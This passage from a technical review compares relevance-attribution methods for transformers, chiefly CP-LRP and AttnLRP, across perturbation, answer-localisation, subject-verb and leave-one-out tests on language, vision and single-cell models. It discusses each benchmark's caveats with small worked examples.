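where x_k is the input after k replacements and N is the number of inputs on the curve. Their faithfulness score is the area between the curves: the area for removing the least relevant first minus the area for removing the most relevant first. A random order scores about zero, since it is as likely as its reverse.

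The test score has the same units as the output, so values for different models are not comparable. It also depends only on the ranking of tokens or pixels, so AttnLRP's relevance scores need not add up to the output.

Some tests add tokens to a blank input instead. Adding the most relevant tokens first produces the same inputs as removing the least relevant first, in reverse order, so the areas under the two curves are identical. Removing the most relevant tokens first is a different test. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive prediction. A method that ranks "superb" first and "wonderful" last does well when tokens are added, because the prediction turns positive at the first step. It does badly when the most relevant tokens are removed first, because the prediction stays positive until the last step.

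The result of a test also depends on which output is recorded. Ali and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct class in one of their tests, while Achtibat and colleagues recorded a logit. An equal drop in all the logits leaves the probability unchanged, so it counts as damage only in the logit test.

### The replacement value and unnatural inputs

Deleting a token shifts the position of every later token, so most tests replace it instead. Ali and colleagues used the placeholder for unknown words. Achtibat and colleagues set the token's whole embedding vector to zero, and did the same with pixels. The choice of replacement can reverse the result in the toy head, whose second token has a score of 0 and a value of 4.

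| Treatment of the first token | Attention weights | Output | Apparent effect of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.75 and 0.25 | 2.5 | |
| Deleted | 0 and 1 | 4 | lowered the output by 1.5 |
| Replaced by a zero vector | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | raised the output by 0.5 |
| Replaced by a placeholder with score 0 and value 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.5 | lowered the output by 1 |

A zero vector has a key of zero, so its attention score is 0 and it still receives half of the attention. CP-LRP and AttnLRP both give the first token positive relevance (1.5 and 0.65), which is correct if the token is replaced with zero and wrong in the other two cases. LRP measures contributions relative to zero, so a test that replaces inputs with zeros may favor it over methods with a different reference point. Achtibat and colleagues used zeros in all their perturbation tests.

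Inputs with many tokens or pixels removed are also unnatural, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Taking the area between the curves for the two removal orders cancels damage common to both, but not damage that depends on the pattern of the removals. For example, scattered missing pixels may lower a model's output more than one missing block of the same total size.

### CP-LRP on nine datasets

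Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP on seven text datasets and two graph datasets. The text models classified sentiment, emotion or hate speech in movie reviews, tweets and dialogues. The graph models were small Graphormers, which are transformers for graphs. One recognized handwritten digits from connected image regions (MNIST), and the other predicted whether a molecule inhibits a particular enzyme (BACE).

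The activation test started from a blank input and added tokens or graph nodes from most to least relevant. The pruning test started from the full input, removed the entries with the smallest absolute relevance first, and measured the squared change in the logits. The table gives the main results, with the mean over all nine datasets.

| Method | Activation, SST-2 | Activation, IMDB | Activation, mean | Pruning error, SST-2 |
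|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.535 | 3.97 |
| Last layer's attention | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.617 | 2.56 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.569 | 2.43 |
| Gradient × attention | 0.821 | 0.872 | 0.658 | 2.26 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.728 | 2.10 |
| + constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.737 | 2.02 |
| + constant normalization scale | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.777 | 1.78 |
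| + both (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.783 | 1.56 |

Higher values are better in the activation test, and lower values are better in the pruning test. SST-2 and IMDB are collections of movie reviews. CP-LRP had the best result on every dataset in both tests.

Most of the improvement over Gradient × Input comes from the normalization rule, which holds the scale constant. On SST-2, this rule raised the activation score by 0.060, and adding the attention rule raised it by another 0.001. Across the nine datasets, the normalization rule alone accounts for about 89% of the average gain. The attention rule alone did not always help. It lowered the activation score on IMDB and increased the pruning error on three datasets, including a set of dialogues where the error rose from 1.57 to 1.69.

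The attention rule helped more in the pruning test on SST-2. With the normalization scale already held constant, also holding the attention weights constant reduced the error from 1.78 to 1.56, about 40% of the total improvement. On the other text datasets, the attention rule's share of the improvement was mostly smaller.

Rollout's average is low partly because it scored only 0.358 on the digit model, hardly better than a random order (0.324), while the last layer's attention scored 0.862. Rollout's pruning error on that model was 115.2, compared with 69.8 for a random order. Combining the attention maps of only two layers lost most of the information in the second layer's map.

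The activation test is equivalent to removing the least relevant tokens first, and the pruning test also starts with tokens that seem not to matter. The results are therefore good evidence that CP-LRP finds tokens that are enough for the prediction, but weaker evidence about whether the prediction fails without them.

### AttnLRP on LLaMA 2

Achtibat and colleagues tested token rankings on LLaMA 2-7b, a language model from 2023, using 4,000 text samples each from Wikipedia articles and IMDB reviews. For Wikipedia, they explained the model's next-word prediction from a context of 512 tokens. For IMDB, they froze the model and trained a final linear layer, which classified 93% of the reviews correctly.

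Their baselines included integrated gradients and AtMan. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a neutral reference input and the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. AtMan perturbs attention scores instead of inputs. It multiplies every attention score that a token receives by 1 − p and scores the token by the resulting change in the output.

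| Method | Wikipedia, most relevant added first (higher is better) | Wikipedia, least relevant added first (lower is better) | Wikipedia, area | Reviews, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 2.31 | 2.38 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Attention rollout | 1.46 | 4.95 | −3.49 | −0.64 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.27 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| AtMan | 4.06 | 0.76 | 3.31 | below 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.74 | −0.31 | 4.05 | 1.23 |
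| CP-LRP | 6.43 | −1.42 | 7.85 | 1.72 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 8.79 | −1.00 | 9.79 | 1.61 |
| AttnLRP | 9.08 | −1.85 | 10.93 | 2.50 |

The standard error of the Wikipedia areas is about 0.14, so AttnLRP's lead over gradient-weighted rollout is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two methods are almost equally good at finding the most relevant tokens. Three quarters of the lead comes from the low end of the ranking, where gradient-weighted rollout is at a disadvantage because it discards negative evidence.

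On Wikipedia, CP-LRP is better than gradient-weighted rollout at identifying the least relevant tokens but much worse at identifying the most relevant ones. On the reviews, it is slightly better overall.

Plain rollout does worse than a random order on both datasets, so the model relies more on the tokens that rollout ranks last. A likely reason is that rollout favors early tokens, while the next word usually depends heavily on the words just before it.

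AtMan's weak results may have a similarly simple cause. For Wikipedia, Achtibat and colleagues found that p = 1 worked best, which sets the token's attention scores to 0. A token with a score of 0 still receives attention. In the toy head, the second token's score is already 0, so suppressing it changes nothing and AtMan gives it no importance. A token with a negative score gains attention when it is suppressed. In the head that chooses between two numbers with scores of ln 3 and −ln 3, setting the second score to 0 raises that number's weight from 0.1 to 0.25.

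### How much of AttnLRP's lead comes from attention

On LLaMA 2, AttnLRP and CP-LRP differ only in their rules for attention and the gated feed-forward layers. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP and replaced these rules one group at a time.

| Rules taken from AttnLRP | Reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 |
| Attention and gates | 2.50 | 10.93 |

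About half of the improvement comes from the gates, where AttnLRP replaces a constant gate with an equal split. The constant gate is Achtibat and colleagues' own extension of CP-LRP. With AttnLRP's attention rules but constant gates, the Wikipedia score is 9.49, slightly below the 9.79 of gradient-weighted rollout. The equal split therefore contributes as much as the attention rules to AttnLRP's first place on Wikipedia.

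The ablation leaves out RelP's combination of constant attention weights with an equal split at the gates, so it is unclear how much a better gate rule alone would have improved CP-LRP.

### AttnLRP on vision transformers

For image models, Achtibat and colleagues removed pixels from 3,200 ImageNet pictures and recorded the logit. They also included KernelSHAP in this test, with each image divided into 100 segments. KernelSHAP estimates the segments' Shapley values by fitting a linear model that predicts the output from which segments are visible.

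The two curves in the next table are for ViT-B-16, and the last three columns give the area between the curves for three models.

| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Area, ViT-B-16 | Area, ViT-L-16 | Area, ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4.71 | 4.71 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AtMan | 5.57 | 6.27 | 0.70 | 1.58 | 0.09 |
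| Attention rollout | 4.87 | 6.17 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.55 | 4.10 | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 4.01 | 6.22 | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | – | – | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.45 | 4.98 | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 1.53 | 7.59 | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 1.48 | 7.67 | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

(The published values for gradient-weighted rollout on ViT-B-16 do not fit together, since its two curves differ by 2.21 and not by 2.60.)

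The γ-rule makes by far the largest difference. On ViT-B-16, it raises CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, while switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP adds another 0.13. With the ε-rule in every linear and convolutional layer, AttnLRP scores 2.79, barely more than gradient-weighted rollout. On ViT-L-32, the difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is 0.07, with a standard error of 0.04 for each method.

A method can fail on only one of the two curves. Integrated gradients and CP-LRP with the ε-rule find pixels whose removal hurts the model, but they are poor at finding pixels it can do without. For integrated gradients, removing the "least relevant" pixels does more damage than removing random ones. This is probably because noisy maps give both large positive and large negative scores to pixels in the important parts of the image. The pixels with large negative scores rank lowest, so removing them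 damages those parts.

Rollout and AtMan show the reverse pattern. They identify dispensable pixels fairly well, but removing the pixels they rank as most relevant does less damage than removing pixels at random. This is partly because both methods score whole patches and so remove whole blocks of the image, whereas a random order of pixels damages every patch at once. The area between the curves corrects for some of this, because a random order of patches would also score about zero. Still, LRP probably benefits from scoring individual pixels, which allows many more possible orders.

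KernelSHAP has the same disadvantage, because it cannot rank pixels within a segment. It still beat CP-LRP with the ε-rule on two of the three models. Someone who does not want to tune γ could reasonably prefer KernelSHAP when explaining only a few images, despite the extra computation.

### Tuning on the reported score

Achtibat and colleagues chose γ with a grid search that maximized the area between the curves, the same measure they then reported. They do not say whether they used separate images for the search. The search had options for softmax, convolutions, linear layers, and the maps into and out of attention, and a full grid over these options would have 1,500 combinations.

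Choosing the best of many settings on the test images inflates the score, but probably only slightly. The standard error on ViT-B-16 is 0.02. If 1,500 settings were equally good and had independent errors of that size, the best score would be about 0.07 too high. That is far too small to explain the 3.5 gain from the γ-rule or the 1.5 lead over KernelSHAP, but it is about half the 0.13 difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. The team tuned both of those methods, however, so both scores may be inflated.

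Achtibat and colleagues tuned the baselines less than LRP. They tuned one or two parameters each for AtMan, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and the two rollout methods, using a subset of the data. They left integrated gradients and KernelSHAP at their default settings. KernelSHAP's defaults include gray as the color of hidden segments, which they kept after finding that a value of 0 gave worse results. LRP's lead over integrated gradients and KernelSHAP therefore reflects some extra tuning.

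Overfitting to the type of test is a more serious concern than overfitting to the images. The search selected settings that work when single pixels are set to zero, and another replacement value might have led to different settings. This concern does not apply to the language models, because the team used the ε-rule throughout and had no γ to tune.

### A test with blurred patches

Lee and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP on ViT-B-16 by replacing four whole patches at a time with a blurred version of the image, which looks less unnatural than zeros. Every method had to rank the same patches, so resolution no longer gave any of them an advantage.

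| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Random order | −0.02 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 |
| DynamicLRP, skipping the softmax | 1.46 |

AttnLRP still outperforms the gradient methods after both changes. DynamicLRP used γ values of 130 for convolutions and 0.001 for linear layers, far from the 0.25 and 0.05 that Achtibat and colleagues recommend. Equal scores with such different settings suggest that the advantage over gradient methods does not depend on one finely tuned pair of γ values.

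The gradient methods may look worse here than they are, because Lee and Millan Arias scored each patch by its most relevant pixel rather than by the sum of its pixels' scores. In a noisy map, a patch can contain one very large positive score even if its total is negative. Summing would have cancelled some of the noise. Their test also included no attention-based method, so it does not show whether LRP would still outperform gradient-weighted rollout when patches are blurred.

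### Newer language models

Bakish and colleagues found that AttnLRP did slightly worse on LLaMA 3 8B than PA-LRP, their own extension of it. The broadest recent comparison is in *Matryoshka Attribution* by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), who developed neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP. They compared their own method with AttnLRP, RelP, several gradient methods and others on GPT-2 Small and three models from 2024 (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B).

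Their test removes parts of the model (attention heads, feed-forward layers and the input) instead of tokens. Each example has two prompts with different correct answers. In one example, the first prompt says that Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to name Mary. The second prompt changes the names so that another answer is correct.

The test keeps the activations of the highest-ranked parts and replaces all the others with those from the second prompt. It then measures how strongly the model still prefers the original answer, scaled so that the preference is 0 when every part has been replaced and 1 when none has. The final score is the area under the curve of this preference as the share of intact parts grows from 0.1% to 100%. A random order scores about 0.25. Scores above 1 are possible because replacing parts that weakened this preference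 strengthens it.

These replacements are activations that the model produces, which avoids the blank inputs of the earlier tests. To match, the LRP methods multiply the modified gradient by the difference between the activations on the two prompts instead of the activation itself, so zero is no longer the reference point.

The table gives the average validation scores over 12 combinations of model and task.

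| Method | Treatment of attention | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | ordinary gradients | 0.46 |
| RelP | constant weights | 0.72 |
| RelP with ordinary attention gradients | relevance reaches queries and keys, no halving | 0.85 |
| AttnLRP with a conserving softmax rule | halving, no remainder | 0.56 |
| AttnLRP | halving, softmax remainder | 1.32 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | ordinary gradients at 10 points | 1.30 |
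| Expected gradients | ordinary gradient at one random point per example | 1.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | learned ranking | 2.06 |

Comparing RelP with AttnLRP is especially useful because they share their rules for normalization, activation functions and gates, so the comparison isolates the effect of the attention rule. The ablation on LLaMA 2 did this only for models with constant gates. AttnLRP's rule is clearly better here, and Arora and colleagues had little reason to favor it, since Arora had used RelP successfully in earlier work.

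The intermediate versions show that most of the gain comes from halving the relevance at each product. Letting gradients reach the queries and keys, which CP-LRP prevents, adds 0.13 to RelP's score, and the halving adds another 0.47.

The conserving softmax rule divides all the relevance of a query's weights among its attention scores, in proportion to the weights. This conserves relevance but cuts AttnLRP's score by more than half. The rule also has to divide by the attention score to turn relevance back into a gradient, so it risks the same instability as the identity rule.

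AttnLRP's advantage over RelP, which treats attention weights as constant, varies with the task. When GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 had to choose the right name, RelP scored 0.25, no better than a random order, while AttnLRP scored 1.40 and 1.35. On the three multiple-choice tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.07. RelP probably does badly on the name task because choosing a name requires attending to the right earlier word, and RelP assigns no relevance to queries and keys.

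AttnLRP is practically tied here with integrated gradients using 10 steps, whereas it had a large lead in the LLaMA 2 tests. It still needs only one backward pass per example instead of 10. Expected gradients matches AttnLRP with a single pass and no special rules. The two gradient methods probably do better here partly because they start from a realistic second prompt instead of a blank input. Averaging over many examples may also remove noise that would spoil the explanation of a single text.

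The learned ranking beat AttnLRP on all 12 combinations in the final test, by 0.74 on average. It had an advantage because it was trained directly on the effect that the test measures. It produces one ranking of the model's parts for a whole task, so it cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer to a particular text.

Arora and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the benchmark's score. It gives equal weight to every percentage point of intact parts, so it depends mostly on how the model performs with a large share of its parts in place. A method that finds the few most important heads but ranks the rest poorly gets little credit. For token scores, the top of the ranking matters most because users typically look only at the top few words.

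## Tests against leave-one-out and against known answers

AttnLRP clearly led CP-LRP in the perturbation tests on language models, but its lead is less consistent in two other kinds of test. The first checks whether the most relevant token is the one that should hold the evidence, such as the answer in a passage. The second compares each token's relevance with its leave-one-out score. AttnLRP does best at finding answers in passages, but CP-LRP beats it on some models and agrees better with leave-one-out on short texts.

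### Finding the answer in a passage

Achtibat and colleagues used questions from SQuAD v2, whose passages have the correct answers marked. They explained the answers of Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, keeping only the questions that the model had answered correctly. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions for which the most relevant token lies inside the marked answer. Overlap compares all positive relevance with the marked answer, so it falls when a method also highlights other words. Both range from 0 to 1.

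| Method | Mixtral, accuracy | Mixtral, overlap | Flan-T5, accuracy | Flan-T5, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Attention rollout | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
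| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

CP-LRP nearly matches AttnLRP on Flan-T5 but falls below plain Gradient × Input on Mixtral, which has gated feed-forward layers and expert routers that Flan-T5 lacks. Achtibat and colleagues replaced CP-LRP's rules on Mixtral with AttnLRP's, one group at a time. The attention rules raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70, the gate rule to 0.78, and the router rule to 0.96, so more than half of the gain came from gates and routers. On Flan-T5, the attention rules added only 0.03 or 0.04. The large gap on Mixtral is therefore mostly evidence against treating gates and router weights as constants, and only weak evidence against doing the same with attention weights.

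AtMan and Grad-CAM do far better here than in the perturbation tests, where both scored below a random order on movie reviews. A likely reason is that the model can copy the answer from one place in the passage, so a method only has to find that place. A review's rating usually depends on many words, and a perturbation test uses the ranking of all of them. Gradient-weighted rollout also finds the right place, but its overlap is low because it highlights much of the surrounding text too.

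Models rely on more than the marked answer. One question asks in which country Normandy is located, and the passage calls Normandy "a region in France". For Mixtral's answer, AttnLRP assigned the most relevance to "France" and CP-LRP assigned the most to "Normandy". The test counts CP-LRP's choice as an error, although the model presumably needs "Normandy" to find the right country. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider the test good enough to show a trend.

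The two methods were also close in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, the study of language-model failures. In one example, the important words, such as "not allowed" and "commas", stated a constraint. Both methods gave these words more relevance than the plain gradient did, and AttnLRP's relevance was more sharply concentrated on them. The study concludes that either method would have served its purpose.

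### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues built a larger test from about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences. In each one, the model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. One to four nouns of the opposite number stand between the verb and its subject, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". A parser identified the subject, which serves as the correct explanation.

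GPT-2 and Llama saw only the text before the verb, while BERT also saw the text after it. The models chose the right verb form in 92% to 97% of the sentences. The team used only those sentences and explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, one of their four measures. It is the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so a subject ranked first scores 1, second 0.5 and fourth 0.25. If the subject has several tokens, the highest-ranked one counts.

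| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Plain gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
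| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |

AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit is best and CP-LRP beats AttnLRP. ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP both hold the attention weights constant. The three methods rank in the same order on both GPT-2 sizes tested, so the ranking is probably not specific to one model.

The other measures mostly agree. However, CP-LRP is slightly ahead of ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small in the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject (0.367 against 0.342), with AttnLRP at 0.318. A fourth measure is based on the assumption that relevance should be positive on the subject and zero or negative everywhere else. Random scores reach 0.50 on it, and all three decomposition methods do worse. Arras and colleagues conclude that the assumption about signs is wrong.

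On BERT-base, the plain gradient (the size of a token's gradient) does about as well as AttnLRP. It measures sensitivity, which can be enough to find a single decisive word. On Llama, the plain gradient does little or no better than random scores.

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ between model families. Gated feed-forward layers may be a cause on Llama, because AttnLRP's equal split at the gates helped on LLaMA 2. But AttnLRP also beats CP-LRP on BERT, which has no such gates.

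The start token may also contribute, since ALTI-Logit gave it high relevance on Llama. The GPT-2 inputs probably had no start token, because the shortest was one token shorter than the shortest Llama input. If CP-LRP also gives the start token high relevance, it should often rank the subject second on Llama.

The published figures fit this. On Llama-3.2-1B, CP-LRP ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 69% of the sentences. The mean reciprocal rank was only 0.533, so the subject must have ranked second in at least 31% of all sentences. For GPT-2 small, the subject ranked second in at most 24%. Ranking the tokens again without the start token would show whether the start token is responsible.

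### Whether the model must rely on the subject

The nouns between subject and verb make the test much better than one with simple sentences. A model that copied the number of the nearest noun would usually fail, so the tested model's high accuracy shows that it uses other evidence. That evidence need not be the subject. In "These keys to the cabinet", the word "these" also indicates the plural, and BERT's input may also include a word such as "their" after the verb. A method that gives these words high relevance may correctly identify what the model uses and still score lower on the test.

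The model can also have a general bias toward one verb form that can't be attributed to any word in the sentence. About two thirds of the correct verbs in the dataset are plural, so a bias toward the plural would often favor the correct verb.

Mistakes in the labels can affect scores more than the choice of method does. An earlier version of the test by Ferrando and colleagues always used the first subject in the sentence as the label, even if it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones. That difference is larger than the gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on the same model.

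A stricter test could keep only the sentences in which changing the subject from "keys" to "key" reverses the model's preference. This would confirm that the subject affects that preference, but not that it is the only word that does.

### A simulated gene network

In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated their data to avoid uncertain labels. Their transformers take the activity of a cell's genes as input instead of words. The team simulated 128 genes, each regulated by ten others, so they knew every direct influence. They trained a model to predict how all the genes respond when an experimenter disturbs one of them, and used LRP with AttnLRP's attention rules to explain the predictions.

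The relevance assigned to the input that specifies the disturbance identified the directly affected genes about as well as the model's predicted changes did. The relevance assigned to the disturbed gene's normal activity also identified them better than chance, but did not show whether the influence was positive or negative.

These results do not separate LRP's errors from the model's. The known network describes the simulation, and the model had learned it only partly. The model's average error over all genes was larger than that of a baseline that always predicts the same average response (0.855 against 0.606). If the model never learned an influence, a relevance score that misses it still explains the model correctly.

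Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore also removed the disturbance input and recorded how the predictions changed. Ignoring signs, the relevance scores had a rank correlation of 0.814 with these changes. Holding the attention weights constant in the upper part of the model barely changed the ranking of the genes. The new ranking had a correlation with the original of 0.999 in one version of the analysis and 0.946 in another.

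In the same study, the better attention rule varied between models. The team classified real cells with three models and scored perturbation tests by the area between the two removal curves.

| Model | LRP, constant attention weights | LRP, AttnLRP's attention rules | Integrated gradients | Gradient × Input | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1.198 | 1.283 | 1.160 | −0.600 | 0.017 |
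| Gemma2-2B | 1.085 | 0.945 | 0.068 | −0.121 | −0.002 |
| scGPT | 4.948 | 5.140 | −1.576 | 0.268 | 0.885 |

Pythia and Gemma are language models that other researchers adapted to read lists of genes, while scGPT was built for cells. The two LRP versions are much closer to each other than to most of the other methods. The version that holds attention weights constant does better than AttnLRP on Gemma, so AttnLRP's advantage in perturbation tests is not universal.

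### Agreement with leave-one-out

A leave-one-out comparison needs no labels because it measures how much the output changes when each input is removed. You et al. ran it on BERT-base with short movie reviews from SST and longer ones from IMDB. They hid one token at a time from the attention layers and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted class. For each review, they correlated these drops with the relevance scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement up to a constant factor and shift, and 0 means no linear relationship.

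The table also gives the results of their perturbation tests, again as the area between the two removal curves.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

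CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two are practically tied on IMDB. In the perturbation test, AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP is ahead on IMDB. Achtibat and colleagues found the opposite for LLaMA 2 on IMDB reviews. LLaMA 2 has gated feed-forward layers and BERT does not, which may explain part of the difference.

Leave-one-out scores lower than both LRP methods in the perturbation test. On SST, it is the best of the three at finding dispensable tokens but the worst at finding the tokens whose joint removal does the most damage. It measures the effect of removing each token while all the others are present, and that effect can change once several tokens are gone. On IMDB, the test is less fair to leave-one-out because it removed blocks of 16 tokens, while the leave-one-out scores are for single tokens.

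You and colleagues divided each set of scores by its sum, which may have affected the correlations. This division normally makes no difference to a correlation, but it reverses the sign if one of the two sums is negative. That could happen more often with AttnLRP than with CP-LRP, because AttnLRP's scores need not add up to the logit. It is unclear how often it happened.

### Which layers cause the difference

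To find where the difference arises, You and colleagues started with AttnLRP and treated the attention weights as constants in some of BERT's 12 layers. In a selection of their results, the effect depends on the dataset and the measure.

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
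| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, switching only the upper half of the layers gives a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than switching every layer. Among single layers, switching layer 10 gives the largest gain, raising the correlation to 0.32. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule causes the most error in the middle and later layers.

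The IMDB results support this conclusion less well. Switching the first nine layers to constant weights helps a little, but switching only the last two lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The same change raises the perturbation score from 6.36 to 6.67, so it is an improvement on the perturbation test but not on the correlation test.

The perturbation scores on SST are too erratic to rank AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Holding the weights constant in layers 2 to 12 gives a score of 0.98, and holding them constant in layer 1 as well lowers it to 0.79. AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP is small compared with that drop of 0.19.

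You et al. observed that several of the middle and later layers spread their attention more evenly. A small example shows how this could hurt AttnLRP. Suppose a head attends equally to 20 tokens, one with a value of 20 and the others with a value of 0, so its output is 1. Hiding the informative token lowers the output to 0, and hiding any other token raises it to about 1.05.

| Method | Informative token | Each other token |
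|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | −0.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.00 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, all attention scores 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, all attention scores −5 | −0.69 | 0.06 |

The attention weights and the output are the same in both AttnLRP rows, since shifting all the scores equally does not change the softmax. With scores of −5 that come from the token vectors, AttnLRP gives the informative token negative relevance, and its correlation with leave-one-out is −1. The example shows a possible cause of the low correlation on SST, but You and colleagues did not test for it.

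### Whether leave-one-out is a fair standard

Leave-one-out is the right measure for predicting what happens when one word is missing. It is less suitable for judging how a method divides an output among the inputs, because inputs can interact. Suppose a model computes 3 × 4 + 10 = 22. Removing either factor of the product lowers the output by 12, and removing the last number lowers it by 10, so the leave-one-out scores add up to 34. AttnLRP splits the product equally and assigns 6, 6 and 10, which add up to 22.

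The two methods rank the inputs in opposite orders, and their correlation is −1, although neither has made a mistake in its calculation.

Duplicate evidence causes the opposite problem. If either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a positive prediction, removing just one changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0 even though the prediction depends on the pair. A relevance method that gives each word half the credit produces scores that differ from leave-one-out but give the user a better idea of the evidence.

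Long reviews probably contain more repetition of this kind. According to You and colleagues, correlated words may be one reason why CP-LRP gains so little on IMDB. If many leave-one-out scores there are close to zero, small irregularities in the model's response can dominate the correlation. In that case, the near tie on IMDB is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

How a token is removed also matters, as in the toy head. You et al. hid tokens, which shifts their attention weight to the remaining ones. They note that this can produce inputs unlike those in the training data.

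CP-LRP's high correlation with leave-one-out is therefore a good reason to prefer CP-LRP for estimating the effect of single deletions in short texts. It does not show that CP-LRP is more faithful in general, especially since leave-one-out did worse than both LRP methods in the perturbation tests.

### Regrouping a product

You et al. also criticize AttnLRP for violating implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Their example is the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, which a network can compute as (2 × 3) × 4 or as 2 × (3 × 4).

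With (2 × 3) × 4, the uniform rule splits the relevance of 24 equally between (2 × 3) and 4, so the 4 gets 12 and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. With 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each.

| Computation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

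The conservation check passes for all three groupings, since the relevance adds up to 24 each time. It cannot show which one to prefer.

The same problem occurs in linear attention, a variant that leaves out the softmax. Its output is a product of queries, keys and values, and a program can compute it as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). The second order is faster for long texts. Under AttnLRP, the queries receive a quarter of the total relevance with the first order and half with the second.

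You and colleagues trained a small network of this kind to recognize handwritten digits with about 85% accuracy. They explained its predictions using both orders of multiplication with the same weights. AttnLRP's two sets of pixel scores correlated at 0.79, while integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical scores for both orders.

The order of multiplication does not explain AttnLRP's poor agreement with leave-one-out in this network, because the correlation was near zero for both orders (0.07 and −0.07). Implementation invariance does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out either, since integrated gradients satisfied it perfectly but had a correlation of −0.37.

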